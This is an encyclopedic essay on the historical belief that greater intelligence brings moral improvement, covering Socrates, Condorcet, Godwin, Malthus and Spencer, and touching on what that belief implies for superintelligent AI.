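# The belief that greater intelligence brings moral improvement: its history from Condorcet to AI

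## The belief and its versions

The belief that greater intelligence brings moral improvement is the view that as minds or civilizations grow more intelligent, they also grow more benevolent, meaning more steadily concerned for the good of others. Condorcet, the French mathematician and philosopher, argued for a form of it in the 1790s. Later writers based it on evolution, the development of the cosmos, or the idea that only peaceful civilizations last, and people now debate it in connection with artificial intelligence. "Intelligence" here means the ability to learn, reason and find effective means to one's ends. It does not mean wisdom, which already includes good judgment about what to aim at, so the claim that wisdom makes people good would be close to true by definition.

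A tyrant can be well read in moral philosophy and run an efficient secret police, while a farmhand who left school at twelve and follows arguments slowly may sit up at night with sick neighbours. A defender of the belief can admit that such people exist, but may reply that they are exceptions to a general trend, that the tyrant lacks some crucial piece of knowledge, or that the trend concerns whole societies over centuries. These replies rest on different claims, and arguments for one claim often don't support the others.

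The differences between these versions matter in the debate about superintelligence, an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. The argument that such an intellect would be dangerous assumes that superintelligence does not imply benevolence, as Müller (2021) points out in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. He contrasts this assumption with a Kantian tradition in which more rational beings understand morality better and are better able to act on it. The assumption denies only that intelligence guarantees benevolence, so someone could accept it and still think that greater intelligence usually makes beings more moral.

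### What rises and what follows

Some writers who hold the belief mean the intelligence of individuals. Others mean a society's accumulated knowledge, which can grow for centuries without people being born more intelligent. Still others mean the development of a whole civilization, including its courts, schools, trade and machines.

Writers differ just as much about what counts as moral improvement. It may be moral knowledge, meaning either true or well-founded beliefs about what is right, or accurate beliefs about what people hold to be right. It may be moral motivation, which is being moved to act on such beliefs. It may also be good conduct, or good outcomes regardless of what anyone intended. Courts and police can improve conduct in a city without making its citizens kinder, and a chemist who cares only about money can invent a drug that saves a million lives.

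People easily slip from one of these versions to another. The psychologists Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine*, ran nine studies of whether people infer morality from intelligence. In an early study, they conveyed an AI system's intelligence by describing its part in a breakthrough in vaccine research. They then switched to neutral descriptions, because participants who rated that system as moral may have been responding to the benefit of a vaccine. Citing the end of smallpox as proof that knowledge makes people good likewise confuses the benefits of knowledge with the morality of the people who have it.

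### Grades of strength

The belief also comes in several strengths.

| Strength | The claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Any sufficiently intelligent being, of any possible kind, is good | A single highly intelligent being that is not good |
| Law-like tendency | In any kind of being, growing intelligence pushes toward goodness, though other forces can outweigh the push | A kind of mind in which intelligence grows and no push appears |
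| Tendency in social beings | The push exists only where there are already social instincts, such as sympathy or a wish for approval | Social beings that grow more intelligent and treat others no better |
| Correlation among humans | More intelligent people behave better on average | Good studies that find no such difference |

Evidence for a weaker claim does not establish a stronger one. Suppose researchers found that more intelligent people commit fewer crimes. The cause might be income, since people with good salaries have less reason to steal. Or intelligence might be the cause, but only in people who already have sympathy for others. A sympathetic person who sees more clearly how an insult will hurt takes more care to avoid giving one, but someone without sympathy could use the same insight to choose a more hurtful insult. So even a solid causal finding in humans would not prove the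 law-like tendency, let alone the necessity.

Myers and Everett apply this to machines. They suggest that evolution may have tied intelligence to morality in humans, but that there may be no such tie in artificial agents, whose motives have a different origin. They add that a positive correlation between intelligence and morality is compatible even with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal.

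Refutations also apply only to some versions of the belief. A learned tyrant is a counterexample to the claim that greater intelligence necessarily brings moral improvement, but not to the claim that it does so on average. A defender of the first claim can answer that the tyrant is not yet intelligent enough to be a counterexample, but then no human being could count as evidence for or against that claim.

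### The four steps

In its fullest form, the belief has four steps, any of which can fail: intelligence leads to moral knowledge, moral knowledge leads to moral motivation, moral motivation leads to good conduct, and good conduct includes treating humans well.

Intelligence may not lead to moral knowledge. A gifted geometer who grows up among slaveholders may spend a lifetime studying conic sections and never ask whether slavery is wrong, because the question doesn't come up in geometry.

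Moral knowledge may not motivate moral behavior. A swindler can predict exactly what the victims will regard as a betrayal, and plan around it, without caring. Myers and Everett therefore distinguish moral competence, the ability to understand, predict and explain moral judgments, from moral motivation. Their human example is the intelligent psychopath. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass*, pooled 23 studies covering 4,376 people and found only a small, though statistically significant, relation between psychopathy and abnormal moral judgment. *Rational, emotional, or both* discusses one explanation, that psychopathic people can tell right from wrong but are too weakly moved by it. The example fits imperfectly, however. In three studies, Cardinale and Marsh (2015), in *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing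 Fear and Physical Harm*, found that psychopathy hardly affects judgments about physically hurting others but does impair judgments about frightening them. Judgments about causing fear also predicted the use of aggression as a means to an end. Some of what looks like indifference may therefore be a gap in moral knowledge that most earlier studies did not examine.

A person who is motivated to act well may still fail to do so. For example, a son believes that he ought to visit his dying father and wants to go, but puts it off each weekend until it is too late.

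A being with excellent morals may not treat humans well. A conservationist who loves animals may be right to shoot every goat on an island if the goats are destroying the last nesting ground of a rare bird. Similarly, a moral being might weigh human interests against others that matter as much or more, and decide against humans.

Because the steps form a chain, modest doubts about each add up. If each step had a 90 percent chance of holding once the previous one had held, the chance that all four held would be 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent. At 70 percent each, it would be 24 percent. Some versions of the belief need fewer steps. For instance, if violent civilizations destroy themselves, the survivors will be peaceful whether or not they have learned any moral truths.

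### The Socratic thesis and weakness of will

The oldest well-known argument for the middle of the chain comes from Plato's *Protagoras*, a dialogue between Socrates and the sophist Protagoras. The two agree that whoever knows what is good and bad will act accordingly. They reject the view, which Socrates attributes to most people, that passion, pleasure or fear can drag knowledge about like a slave.

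Socrates starts from the common remark that a man drinks too much, knowing that it is bad, because pleasure overcomes him. He asks what makes the drinking bad, and people can point only to later pains such as disease and poverty. Painful things like surgery and military training count as good only because they lead to pleasure or relief. So "good" and "pleasant" name the same thing, and one word can replace the other. The remark then becomes the absurd claim that the man does what is bad, knowing that it is bad, because the good overcomes him. It makes sense only if he accepted a larger evil in exchange for a smaller good, and Socrates assumes that nobody would do this if he could see their true sizes. The man must have misjudged them. Pleasures close at hand look larger than distant ones, just as nearby objects do, and an "art of measurement" that corrects for distance would save him. Socrates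 concludes that what people call being overcome by pleasure is ignorance, and that "no one willingly goes after evil or what he thinks to be evil."

The argument assumes that the good is the same as the pleasant. Protagoras at first objects that some pleasant things are not good, and Socrates later invites his listeners to take the assumption back, since all his conclusions depend on it. A more important problem for the belief about intelligence is that the goods and evils Socrates weighs are mostly the agent's own, such as his health, wealth and pain. Socrates even lists dominion over others among the results that make present hardship worthwhile. The learned tyrant could master the art of measurement and become a more farsighted tyrant. To get from measurement to virtue, Socrates needs the further premise that honorable action is also pleasant and useful, which his listeners grant without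 asking for an argument.

The standing counterexample is weakness of will, acting freely and intentionally against one's own judgment of what would be best. In Book VII of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle objected that Socrates' view "plainly contradicts the observed facts," but his own account concedes much to Socrates. A person can have knowledge without using it, as someone asleep or drunk does, and strong appetite puts people in a similar state. They may still say the right words, much as a drunk man can recite the verses of the philosopher Empedocles. Aristotle concludes that people overcome by passion keep the general principle but lose their grasp of the particular case ("this thing here is one of those I should avoid"). On that account, the weak-willed man lacks a kind of knowledge when he acts, though greater intelligence would not obviously supply it.

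The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) recounts how the dispute continued in the twentieth century. R. M. Hare sided with Socrates. He held that people who sincerely judge that they ought to do something are assenting to a command addressed to themselves, and that assenting to a command means carrying it out if they can. Someone who fails to act was therefore either unable to, like Medea overcome by her passions, or did not sincerely make the judgment and was only repeating what other people call right. J. L. Austin described a case that seems to fit neither explanation. A diner at an Oxford high table, where the ice cream has been cut into one portion each, calmly takes two. He is not driven by an irresistible force, and he may well be acting against his own principles.

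Donald Davidson tried to explain how such action is possible while keeping a link between judgment and motive. He accepted that people most want to do what they judge best, and that they do what they most want if they believe they are free to. But he distinguished judging an act best in light of all the reasons considered from judging it best unconditionally. A weak-willed person makes the first judgment about an act but not the second, and so does something else.

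Austin's diner seems to be a real case. If so, knowing what is best does not guarantee doing it, at least in humans. People still tend to do what they think best, and greater intelligence may strengthen that tendency in the cases Socrates had in mind, where someone misjudges a distant harm. But the diner has not misjudged anything, and it is hard to see how further calculation would help him.

### Moral realism and moral internalism

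Later arguments for the belief rely largely on two philosophical positions. One concerns whether there are moral truths for intelligence to discover, and the other concerns whether discovering them would motivate someone to act on them.

Moral realism, as used here, is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) defines it more thinly, as the view that moral claims purport to report facts and some of them succeed. The encyclopedia's *Moral Anti-Realism* calls this minimal realism, and reserves "robust" for realism that also holds the facts to be objective. A robust realist thinks that slavery was wrong even where everybody approved of it, and that people who came to condemn it discovered a moral truth. If so, better minds might discover more such truths, as they do in mathematics. Without realism,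 intelligence can still help us learn accurately what people value, but there is no independent truth on which all intelligent beings should converge.

Critics of moral realism point to deep moral disagreement. Some realists reply that most of it comes from disagreement about ordinary facts, and others blame the distorting effect of emotion and self-interest. Greater intelligence should help to settle disputes about facts, but it may do little against self-interest, and a clever person with something to gain can find better excuses.

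Moral internalism is the view that sincerely judging an act right brings some motivation to do it. Externalists hold that the judgment moves only people who also have a suitable desire, such as a desire to be moral or a concern for others. The test case is the amoralist, a person who seems to make moral judgments but is wholly unmoved by them. Externalists say such a person is possible. Internalists generally answer that the amoralist is irrational, does not understand moral words, or is insincere.

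The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) sets out the main arguments over whether moral judgment motivates by itself. Michael Smith, an internalist, argues that it does. If a woman who protests outside abortion clinics becomes convinced that abortion is permissible, we expect her to stop protesting, and a built-in link between judgment and motive would explain why. Externalists answer that a standing desire to do right would explain it equally well. Adina Roskies argued that patients with damage to the ventromedial cortex, a region at the front of the brain, are real amoralists, people who make moral judgments without being moved by them. These patients do normally on tests of intelligence and reasoning, and their moral judgments match other people's, but they often fail to act on those judgments and lack the usual bodily response to emotionally charged material.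 Her critics reply that the patients may not fully grasp moral concepts, or may be motivated after all.

Internalism gives the belief only limited support. Contemporary internalists claim only that a moral judgment brings some motivation, which stronger desires can defeat. Almost all philosophers today have abandoned the far stronger view, which Mackie attributed to Plato, that knowing the good overrides every contrary inclination. Internalists usually respond to the amoralist by saying that an unmoved person has not really made a moral judgment. This protects the step from moral knowledge to motivation but makes the earlier step, from intelligence to moral knowledge, harder to defend. On this view, an intellect could predict every human verdict on right and wrong without making any moral judgments of its own.

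Externalism leaves room for a weaker version of the belief. David Brink observes that if sympathy is a deep and common feature of human psychology, as Hume thought, moral motivation can be "widespread and predictable" among humans without being necessary. This supports a tendency toward moral motivation in social beings, but gives no reason to expect one in beings without sympathy.

Philosophers still disagree on both questions. In the 2020 survey reported in PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 62 percent of those who answered accepted or leaned toward moral realism and 26 percent toward anti-realism. On moral motivation, 41 percent accepted or leaned toward internalism and 39 percent toward externalism.

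## Condorcet's argument that knowledge makes people good

Socrates attributed bad conduct to a person's misjudgment, and Condorcet applied a similar idea to whole societies. He argued that people would become more just and benevolent as knowledge spread, with no fixed limit to the improvement. He wrote the argument in 1793 and 1794, while hiding from a revolutionary government that had ordered his arrest, and died in prison before it was published. It was published in French in 1795 as a *Sketch* for a longer work. The 1796 English translation is titled *Outlines of an Historical View of the Progress of the Human Mind*. The first nine chapters, which he called epochs, cover history from the first hunting bands to the French Republic, and in the tenth he predicts the future.

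Condorcet called human "perfectibility" indefinite, and both words can mislead. Keith Baker, who retranslated the Tenth Epoch of Condorcet's *Sketch for a Historical Picture of the Progress of the Human Mind* (2004), often prefers "betterment," because the English word "perfectibility" now suggests absolute perfection more strongly than the French word did. Condorcet gives "indefinite" two senses. A quantity may rise forever toward a ceiling it never reaches, as the series 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 approaches 1, or it may eventually exceed any given number. He admits that nobody knows which sense applies to human improvement.

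### The argument of the Tenth Epoch

Condorcet makes much of his case in rhetorical questions, but the text supports this reconstruction:

1. People naturally feel pleasure and pain at the pleasure and pain of others, and benevolence can grow from this.
2. Most actions that harm the general welfare come from a mistaken view of one's own interest. Violent passions come from habits based on miscalculation, or from not knowing how to resist a first impulse.
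3. Every vice and crime goes back to the laws, institutions and prejudices of the country where it occurs.
4. Progress in the moral and political sciences corrects the miscalculations, and leads to laws that bring each person's interest into line with the common interest.
5. The prosperity that follows from better technology and better laws disposes people to humanity, benevolence and justice.
6. All this knowledge will keep growing and will reach everyone.

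He concludes that moral goodness can improve indefinitely, and that nature has joined "truth, happiness, and virtue" by an unbreakable chain.

The claim about mistaken interest is more modest than the Socratic one, because Condorcet calls mistaken interest only the most frequent cause of harmful action. A baker who mixes chalk into his flour makes a little extra money but loses his customers when they find out. If they are bound to find out, he has misjudged his interest. Condorcet's remark about impulses also partly addresses weakness of will, since a gambler who knows his habits can leave his purse at home.

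Condorcet also admits that knowledge and virtue have so often been found separately that people have thought them incompatible. He says they become inseparable once knowledge has reached a certain level in many nations at once and has spread through the whole mass of a people. A learned tyrant in an ignorant country is therefore not a counterexample. But by Condorcet's own account no society had yet met these conditions, so the history in his first nine epochs could not show what happens when one does.

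### Schools, arithmetic and the equality of women

Condorcet wanted to end dependence by giving people enough instruction to manage their affairs, know their rights and duties, judge actions for themselves and see through quacks. He did not expect everyone to become a scholar, and he accepted that talent would remain unequal. But he argued that among people with a common language and a basic education, the gifted benefit everyone else too, because others can follow what they say and need not trust them blindly.

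Schooling and science would also speed each other up. Condorcet estimated that in the most enlightened countries barely one in fifty people with natural talent received the instruction to develop it, so general schooling would multiply the number of scientists. Their discoveries would then become easier to teach. He observed that a young man leaving school in the 1790s might know more mathematics than Newton had learned or discovered.

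He also wanted to apply probability to morals and politics. A glance at the facts may show that a law does far more good than harm, but when the two nearly balance, people have to count and measure. On his view, the same mathematics could also reduce vice without moral teaching, by removing some of its causes. A labouring family lived on what its head could earn, so his death might ruin it, and Condorcet regarded the recurring ruin of such families as a constant source of corruption. He proposed pooled savings funds, calculated from the probabilities of survival and interest rates, to support the old, widows and orphans and to give young people the capital to start work.

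Condorcet thought that men and women had unequal rights because men had abused their strength, and that no difference in body, intellect or moral feeling could justify this inequality. He expected that ending it would make family life happier and spread the domestic virtues, which he considered the source of all the others. It would also help educate men, since instruction could not become general without the help of mothers.

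Condorcet predicted that people would gradually come to see war as the worst of crimes once they had gained more knowledge and regained the right to decide how their own lives and money were used. Wars over royal inheritance would end first. Trade rivalries would then fade, nations would form permanent confederations, and people would put wars in the same class as assassinations.

Part of this prediction came true. Governments came to treat aggressive war as wrong, and in 1928 the major powers renounced war by treaty. But eleven years later the deadliest war in history began, with some of the best-educated nations in the world on both sides.

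Condorcet's benevolence also had limits. He condemned Europe's treachery and "sanguinary contempt" toward people of other colours and creeds, and looked forward to the end of the slave trade. Yet he predicted, as part of progress, that European settlers would civilize the "savage nations" of the Americas or cause them to disappear, even without conquest. Later writers turned such assumptions into explicit rankings of peoples.

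### How much the laws have to do

The dishonest baker shows why Condorcet's argument needs laws as well as schools. If nobody will ever test the flour, cheating may be in the baker's interest, and better calculation will not make him honest. A law requiring inspections changes the calculation. Condorcet thought the purpose of legislation was to merge each person's interest with everyone's, and that the best constitution would make virtue easy and temptations few. He attributed even the habit of examining one's own conduct to the study of morality together with greater social equality.

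Condorcet's argument does not require people to become more intelligent. He says that the power of the human intellect may stay the same while its methods, instruments and language improve. He adds that some political truths are useful only when they are generally known, so a genius who alone knew them would change little. He suggests only at the end that the intellectual and moral faculties themselves might improve through education and heredity, and he offers this as a conjecture that would add to hopes he already considers well founded.

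But if good laws make good citizens, someone must first make those laws. Kant had described this difficulty a decade earlier in *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* (1784). Man needs a master to make him obey just laws, but the master is also a man and needs a master himself. Kant thought a just constitution would require a correct idea of what it should be, long experience, and a good will ready to accept it, which knowledge and experience do not supply.

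Condorcet's answer is to have an educated people choose and supervise its officials, rather than rely on a single master. This helps against a corrupt minister, but less against a majority that understands its own interest well and votes to live at the expense of a minority.

### Godwin's stronger claim

The English philosopher William Godwin relied much less on law than Condorcet did. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Godwin* (2000) explains, he argued that government corrupts people and keeps them ignorant, and that the spread of knowledge will make government increasingly unnecessary. His argument therefore depends more than Condorcet's on knowledge improving conduct directly.

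Godwin's *Enquiry Concerning Political Justice*, first published in 1793 and later revised, argues from the nature of voluntary action that knowledge makes people good. To act voluntarily is to act with foresight. A man fills his glass because he expects the wine to taste good, or because he wants to show goodwill to the company. Either way, he has judged that drinking is desirable, so his action began in an opinion. When appetite and reason conflict, two opinions are competing, and Godwin thinks we may hope that the better founded one will eventually win. As long as the understanding clearly perceives that some conduct is right, he says, it "will infallibly be adopted."

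Godwin's argument is weakened by how much he counts as an opinion. He says that even a drunkard, at the moment he decides to drink, believes he has the best of reasons, though he may regret it within the hour. If every desire that leads to action comes with such a judgment, then actions do always follow opinions, but better reasoning might not change them.

Godwin also argues that a man at the height of sexual pleasure will lose his passion if he hears that his father is dead or that someone has stolen his favourite horse, "so vast is the power which a mere proposition possesses." But the news has this effect by causing grief or alarm, so it might not distract a man who did not care about the loss.

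Godwin's appendix, *Of the Connection Between Understanding and Virtue*, comes closest to the belief that intelligence itself makes people good. He asks whether great intellectual power can exist without a strong sense of justice. He remarks that readers of poetry often find considerable virtue in Milton's Satan, who rebelled because he saw no sufficient reason for God's superior rank. The example works against Godwin, because Satan reasons well about an injustice to himself and then ruins Adam and Eve, who have done him no harm.

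Godwin later softened his view. According to Gough Thomas's *William Godwin*, the first edition of Godwin's work treated being morally right as the same thing as being intellectually correct, an idea he came to see as a remnant of his training in a sect that believed salvation came from understanding divine truth. When he revised the work, he gave the emotions a role in moving people to act.

### Hume on what reason can correct

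That revision brought Godwin closer to David Hume, who had argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that reason alone never moves anyone to act. Through reason we can learn what is true and what causes what, but such facts do not move us unless we already care about something they affect. Hume allowed that a passion may be unreasonable, but only if it depends on a false belief or leads us to choose means that will not achieve our end.

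This is a serious objection to Godwin's original position, but much of Condorcet's position survives it. Even on Hume's account, reason can correct the miscalculations that Condorcet blames for most harm. If a man hates his neighbour because he wrongly believes the neighbour poisoned his dog, the truth may end the hatred, but it may make matters worse if he hates the neighbour for being richer and happier. To deal with the envious man, Condorcet has to rely on the sympathy he thinks everyone has by nature, or on laws that deter people from acting on envy.

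### Rousseau and Kant on learning without goodness

Jean-Jacques Rousseau had already argued in his *Discourse on the Arts and Sciences* that progress in these fields had corrupted morals. The essay won a prize from the Academy of Dijon in 1750, on the question whether the restoration of the sciences and arts had refined moral practices. Its thesis prepared the way for his later criticism of society, as the website Great Thinkers notes in *Discourse on the Sciences and the Arts (First Discourse)*. Rousseau argued that learning grows out of idleness and pride and then feeds them, that people come to honour a clever book more than a good deed, and that polite manners help them hide their contempt for one another. The essay made him famous, though he later called it "mediocre at best."

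Rousseau took his examples largely from antiquity, preferring austere Sparta to cultivated Athens. But Athens was also richer and more commercial than Sparta, so the comparison cannot show that learning corrupted its morals. Condorcet's history has the opposite bias. In the Sixth Epoch, on the decline of learning in the Middle Ages, he blames ignorance for ferocity, cruelty and treachery, although conquest and poverty also contributed.

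The same chapter contains an example that better supports Rousseau. In Jonathan Bennett's modern English version, *Sketch for an Historical Picture of the Advances of the Human Mind*, Condorcet calls domestic slavery a disgrace to the best days of "learned, free Greece" and says that it ended under ignorant conquerors. He gives three reasons, none of them an advance in science: the conquerors had serfs to do the work, many of the slaves they found came from their own peoples, and Christian morality taught universal brotherhood. He adds that the serfs were often hardly better off than the slaves. This weakens the example but does not explain why the Greeks kept slaves despite their philosophy.

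Kant accepted part of Rousseau's complaint. He wrote in 1784 that Europeans had become highly cultured through art and science, and perhaps too civilized in their manners, but were still far from being able to consider themselves moral. He thought that love of honour and outward decorum produce only an imitation of morality, and he called any good that does not come from a morally good disposition "nothing but pretense and glittering misery." A merchant who keeps his promises because his reputation depends on it is civilized, but he only imitates morality.

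Part of Condorcet's argument depends on law. By aligning private interest with the common good, a legislator can get a selfish baker to sell unadulterated flour. That may satisfy someone who cares only about outcomes, but Condorcet also promised that "active and enlightened benevolence" would become habitual in almost everyone. Enforcing a law against bad flour does not make the baker benevolent. Condorcet might answer that people who live for generations under fair laws, without fear or want, come to like acting fairly. This claim about how habits form is plausible, but he gives little evidence for it.

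Kant still expected progress, but through conflict. He thought that people want company but also want their own way, and that this "unsocial sociability" drives them to compete and so to develop their talents. War and the cost of preparing for it would eventually exhaust states and push them into a league, which they could have formed from the start if they had followed reason. This requires less virtue, at least at first, than Condorcet's expectation that nations would give up war because their citizens condemned it. But Kant also thought that states could not properly educate their citizens until they stopped wasting resources on expansion, so most of the moral improvement that Condorcet expected to produce peace would have to come after it.

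### Malthus on population and passion

Thomas Robert Malthus replied to both Condorcet and Godwin in *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798). He assumes that people need food and that sexual passion will remain roughly as it is. He argues that unchecked population grows by multiplication, while food grows only by addition. To test Godwin's ideal society, he imagines a Britain of seven million people without war, inequality or anxiety about supporting children. He lets the population double every 25 years and generously allows the food supply to grow by enough to feed another seven million in the same time.

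| Years from the start | Population (millions) | People the food can support (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 25 | 14 | 14 |
| 50 | 28 | 21 |
| 75 | 56 | 28 |
| 100 | 112 | 35 |

Malthus's point was that misery would prevent the surplus millions from ever existing. Within fifty years, he argued, hunger would bring back theft, fraud and violence in a society where no bad institution had caused them. He called human institutions "mere feathers that float on the surface" compared with these deeper causes. This directly contradicts Condorcet's claim that every crime can be traced to laws and prejudices. Malthus agreed with Condorcet that plenty encourages benevolence, but denied that plenty could last.

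Condorcet had foreseen the objection that population would outgrow the food supply. He thought the danger very distant, and said that nobody could guess how future science would produce food. If a limit did arrive, people would by then have outgrown superstitious ideas about sex. They would understand that they owed future generations happiness rather than mere existence, and would have fewer children. Malthus replied that population had pressed against the food supply throughout history. He took Condorcet's remedy to be either promiscuity that would prevent breeding or "something else as unnatural," and said that it would destroy the virtue that reformers wanted.

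Condorcet has proved more accurate than Malthus on this point. Food production has since grown faster than population, and birth rates have fallen far in rich, well-educated countries, largely through contraception, which Malthus objected to. Most couples who limit their families probably do so for their own reasons and not from a duty to humanity, so the decline shows that knowledge can change how people act, but not that it makes them more benevolent.

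Godwin at first gave a weaker answer, which Malthus quotes. He argued that three quarters of the habitable earth was uncultivated, so overpopulation might be "myriads of centuries" away, and that sexual passion might eventually die out. In 1801 he replied to the *Essay* that prudence already led many people to delay or avoid marriage. Malthus gave more room to such "moral restraint" in his second edition of 1803. In his long reply to Malthus, *Of Population* (1820), Godwin was again more hopeful about people's ability to limit their numbers. He also disputed Malthus's American evidence, arguing that immigration accounted for much of the population growth there.

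The *Essay* also contains an argument about reason and passion that does not depend on food supply. Malthus calls man a "compound being," part reason and part bodily appetite. Hunger, drink or desire can drive people to commit acts while fully aware that they harm society. He compares predicting conduct from reason alone to calculating how fast a body falls in a vacuum and expecting the same speed in air.

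He uses this to argue against Godwin's claim that truth, when "adequately communicated," always prevails over error. If "adequately" means well enough to change what someone does, then truth always prevails, but often nobody can communicate it that well. If it means only well enough to convince the intellect, then truth can be adequately communicated where it can be proved, but it does not always prevail. Even this account does not cover Austin's diner, who seems to take his second ice cream without any strong craving.

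Malthus also objected to the word "indefinite," arguing that a limit can exist even if nobody knows where it lies. Breeders had given Leicestershire sheep smaller heads and legs, and nobody could say exactly how far they might go, but the heads would never become as small as a rat's. Malthus was responding to Condorcet's hope for longer lives, and he was too sceptical about the facts, since average lifespans have more than doubled. His logic still applies to morals, because people becoming less cruel in some ways does not show that they can improve without end, although it is compatible with Condorcet's more cautious sense of a rise toward an unknown ceiling.

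### The jury theorem and the "intelligence explosion"

*Nicolas de Condorcet and the First Intelligence Explosion Hypothesis* (Prasad, 2019) argues that Condorcet was the first to model an "intelligence explosion" mathematically. Many people associate that idea with the mathematician I. J. Good, who suggested in the 1960s that a machine smarter than humans could build a still smarter one, and so on. Prasad uses the term more broadly, for any view that accelerating knowledge and technology radically change humanity.

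The mathematics comes from Condorcet's 1785 book on voting. Suppose that *n* people, with *n* odd, vote on whether a statement is true. Each is right with the same probability *p*, independently of the others, and votes honestly. The probability that the majority is right is

P(n) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of n. If *p* is more than one half, this probability approaches 1 as the group grows. With *p* at 60 percent, a majority of three is right about 65 percent of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98 percent. Prasad calls the limit "Condorcet's singularity." In his reading, better group decisions lead to better schooling and health, which raise *p* and *n*, which improve decisions further.

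By Prasad's broad definition, Condorcet has a good claim to be an early proponent. In the Tenth Epoch, he describes science and instruction as accelerating each other, and predicts longer lives and perhaps stronger minds. Good's idea is much harder to find there, because Condorcet describes no mind that redesigns itself. His main argument holds the strength of the intellect constant, and his conjecture about better faculties relies on education and inheritance, modelled on the breeding of domestic animals.

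The jury theorem also does not model an intelligence explosion. It has no term for time and no feedback, which Prasad supplies from Condorcet's other views. Its gains also shrink as voters are added, with an increase from 101 voters to 201 raising the chance of a correct majority by only about two percentage points. Calling Condorcet the first to predict such an explosion would require ruling out earlier writers. Prasad presents Ray Kurzweil, the idea's best-known recent proponent, as having reached similar predictions independently, so the similarity is not evidence that Condorcet influenced him.

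Condorcet's jury theorem matters more for moral knowledge. Prasad interprets Condorcet as holding that moral claims can be more or less probable, and that a group may reach well-supported moral conclusions that no individual could verify. But if each voter is right only 40 percent of the time, a majority of 101 voters is right only about 2 percent of the time. The theorem also requires voters to judge independently, which they don't do when they share a prejudice. Condorcet supported the equality of women, but a vote on it in the 1790s would almost certainly have gone against him, and adding voters with the same upbringing would not have helped.

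### Premises that depend on human nature

Much of Condorcet's argument relies on human traits that other kinds of minds might not share, most obviously natural sympathy. He says that nature has planted the seeds of benevolence in human hearts and that knowledge and liberty make them grow. In a being without those seeds, the same knowledge would have no benevolence to develop. Kant said in a note to his essay that we do not know how things stand with the inhabitants of other planets.

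The claim that wrongdoers mistake their own interest also depends on humans needing and fearing one another. People who cheat risk being caught, and they will need others when they are old or ill. A being that needed nothing from its neighbours and had nothing to fear from them could calculate its interest perfectly and find no reason to spare them. Laws could give it a reason only by offering or threatening something it cared about, as fines, prison and disgrace do for most humans. Condorcet's forecast about war similarly assumes that the people who decide on a war will lose their own lives and money in it.

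Condorcet's view that unequal talent is harmless holds only if ordinary people understand the gifted well enough to judge them. If the gap became too wide for that, ordinary people would again have to trust someone whose reasoning they could not check, which is the condition he wanted education to end.

If prosperity makes people kinder, it does so by relieving the hunger and fear that had made them hard. It would give no new concern for others to a being that had never known either. In his objection, Malthus was also describing people who already care about the general interest but whose appetites get in the way. Without bodily cravings, he says, they would not hesitate to decide against acts that harm that interest. A mind without a body might therefore escape the forces that he thought would always disturb human reason, but if it did not care about the general interest, it would still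 have no reason to avoid the harm.

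## Evolution as a source of moral progress

Condorcet expected schools and laws to make people better. The English philosopher Herbert Spencer argued in *Social Statics* (1851) that living in society would improve them without any plan, as surely as labour thickens the skin of a workman's hand. Spencer became the best-known defender of evolutionary progressivism, the view that evolution tends toward higher forms of life and that moral improvement is part of that trend. *Social Statics* appeared eight years before Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, and its argument does not use natural selection.

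### Spencer's proof that evil must disappear

Spencer's chapter "The Evanescence of Evil" treats all evil as a mismatch between a creature's constitution and its conditions. Spencer thinks this covers a shrub withering in poor soil, an emigrant missing home, and a bachelor too poor to marry. People harm one another because they still have part of the character that suited their ancestors, who lived by preying on others. Population growth has since forced people to live close together. Social life requires people who can satisfy all their desires without preventing anyone else from doing the same, and people are not yet like that.

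Spencer then sets out the argument in steps:

1. Every imperfection is an unfitness for the conditions of life.
2. Unfitness means having too much of some faculty or too little of it.
3. A faculty shrinks when conditions leave it idle, and grows when they strain it.
4. The shrinking and growing continue as long as any excess or deficiency remains.
5. All unfitness, and with it all imperfection, must therefore disappear.

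He thought this conclusion as certain as the conclusion that all men will die.

Spencer's evidence was that bodies and minds change with use. A blacksmith's arm grows large, and a musician learns to hear an error of a semitone. Greyhounds taken to the high Andes ran out of breath, but after several generations their descendants had better lungs. These examples involve different processes. The blacksmith's children do not inherit the arm he built through exercise, while the greyhounds' descendants may have had better lungs because the dogs that coped with thin air left more puppies. Spencer's theory depended on children inheriting what their parents gained through exercise, and biologists have since found that they generally do not. Each generation therefore has to learn restraint from its elders and its laws, so moral progress again depends on education, as it did for Condorcet.

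Adaptation can also suit people to bad conditions. One of Spencer's own examples is the drunkard who needs more and more spirits to get drunk. If slaves came to want only to obey, and their masters enjoyed giving orders, everyone's desires would be satisfied, so the arrangement would not be evil by Spencer's definition.

Spencer believed that injustice ruins the people who try to profit from it. Earlier in the book, he points out that kings who debased their coins later had to borrow at higher interest, and that the East India Company was some £50 million in debt after all its conquests. He also wrote that slavery had disappointed the planters and that the southern American states were abandoning it one after another, but they were not, and slavery there remained profitable for slave owners until a civil war ended it.

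Spencer later lost some of his confidence. In his 1892 revision of *Social Statics*, he removed the step-by-step proof, retitled the chapter "The Evanescence [? Diminution] of Evil," and added a closing note that the conclusions need large qualifications. He wrote that changes of climate will force people to migrate and adapt again, and that some peoples live in places too harsh for adaptation to improve them much. He added that adaptation slows as it nears completion, so it could become perfect only in infinite time. This matches the more cautious of Condorcet's two senses of "indefinite" improvement.

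### How self-interest and concern for others come to agree

In *The Data of Ethics* (1879), Spencer used the family to explain how people could come to act well without inner struggle. A mother who gets up at night to feed her child loses sleep, but she usually wants to do it, so her happiness and the child's largely coincide. Spencer expected concern for people outside the family to become just as spontaneous, though never as strong. People would enjoy helping others but wouldn't do it for the enjoyment, much as a miser thinks about money and not about the pleasure of owning it.

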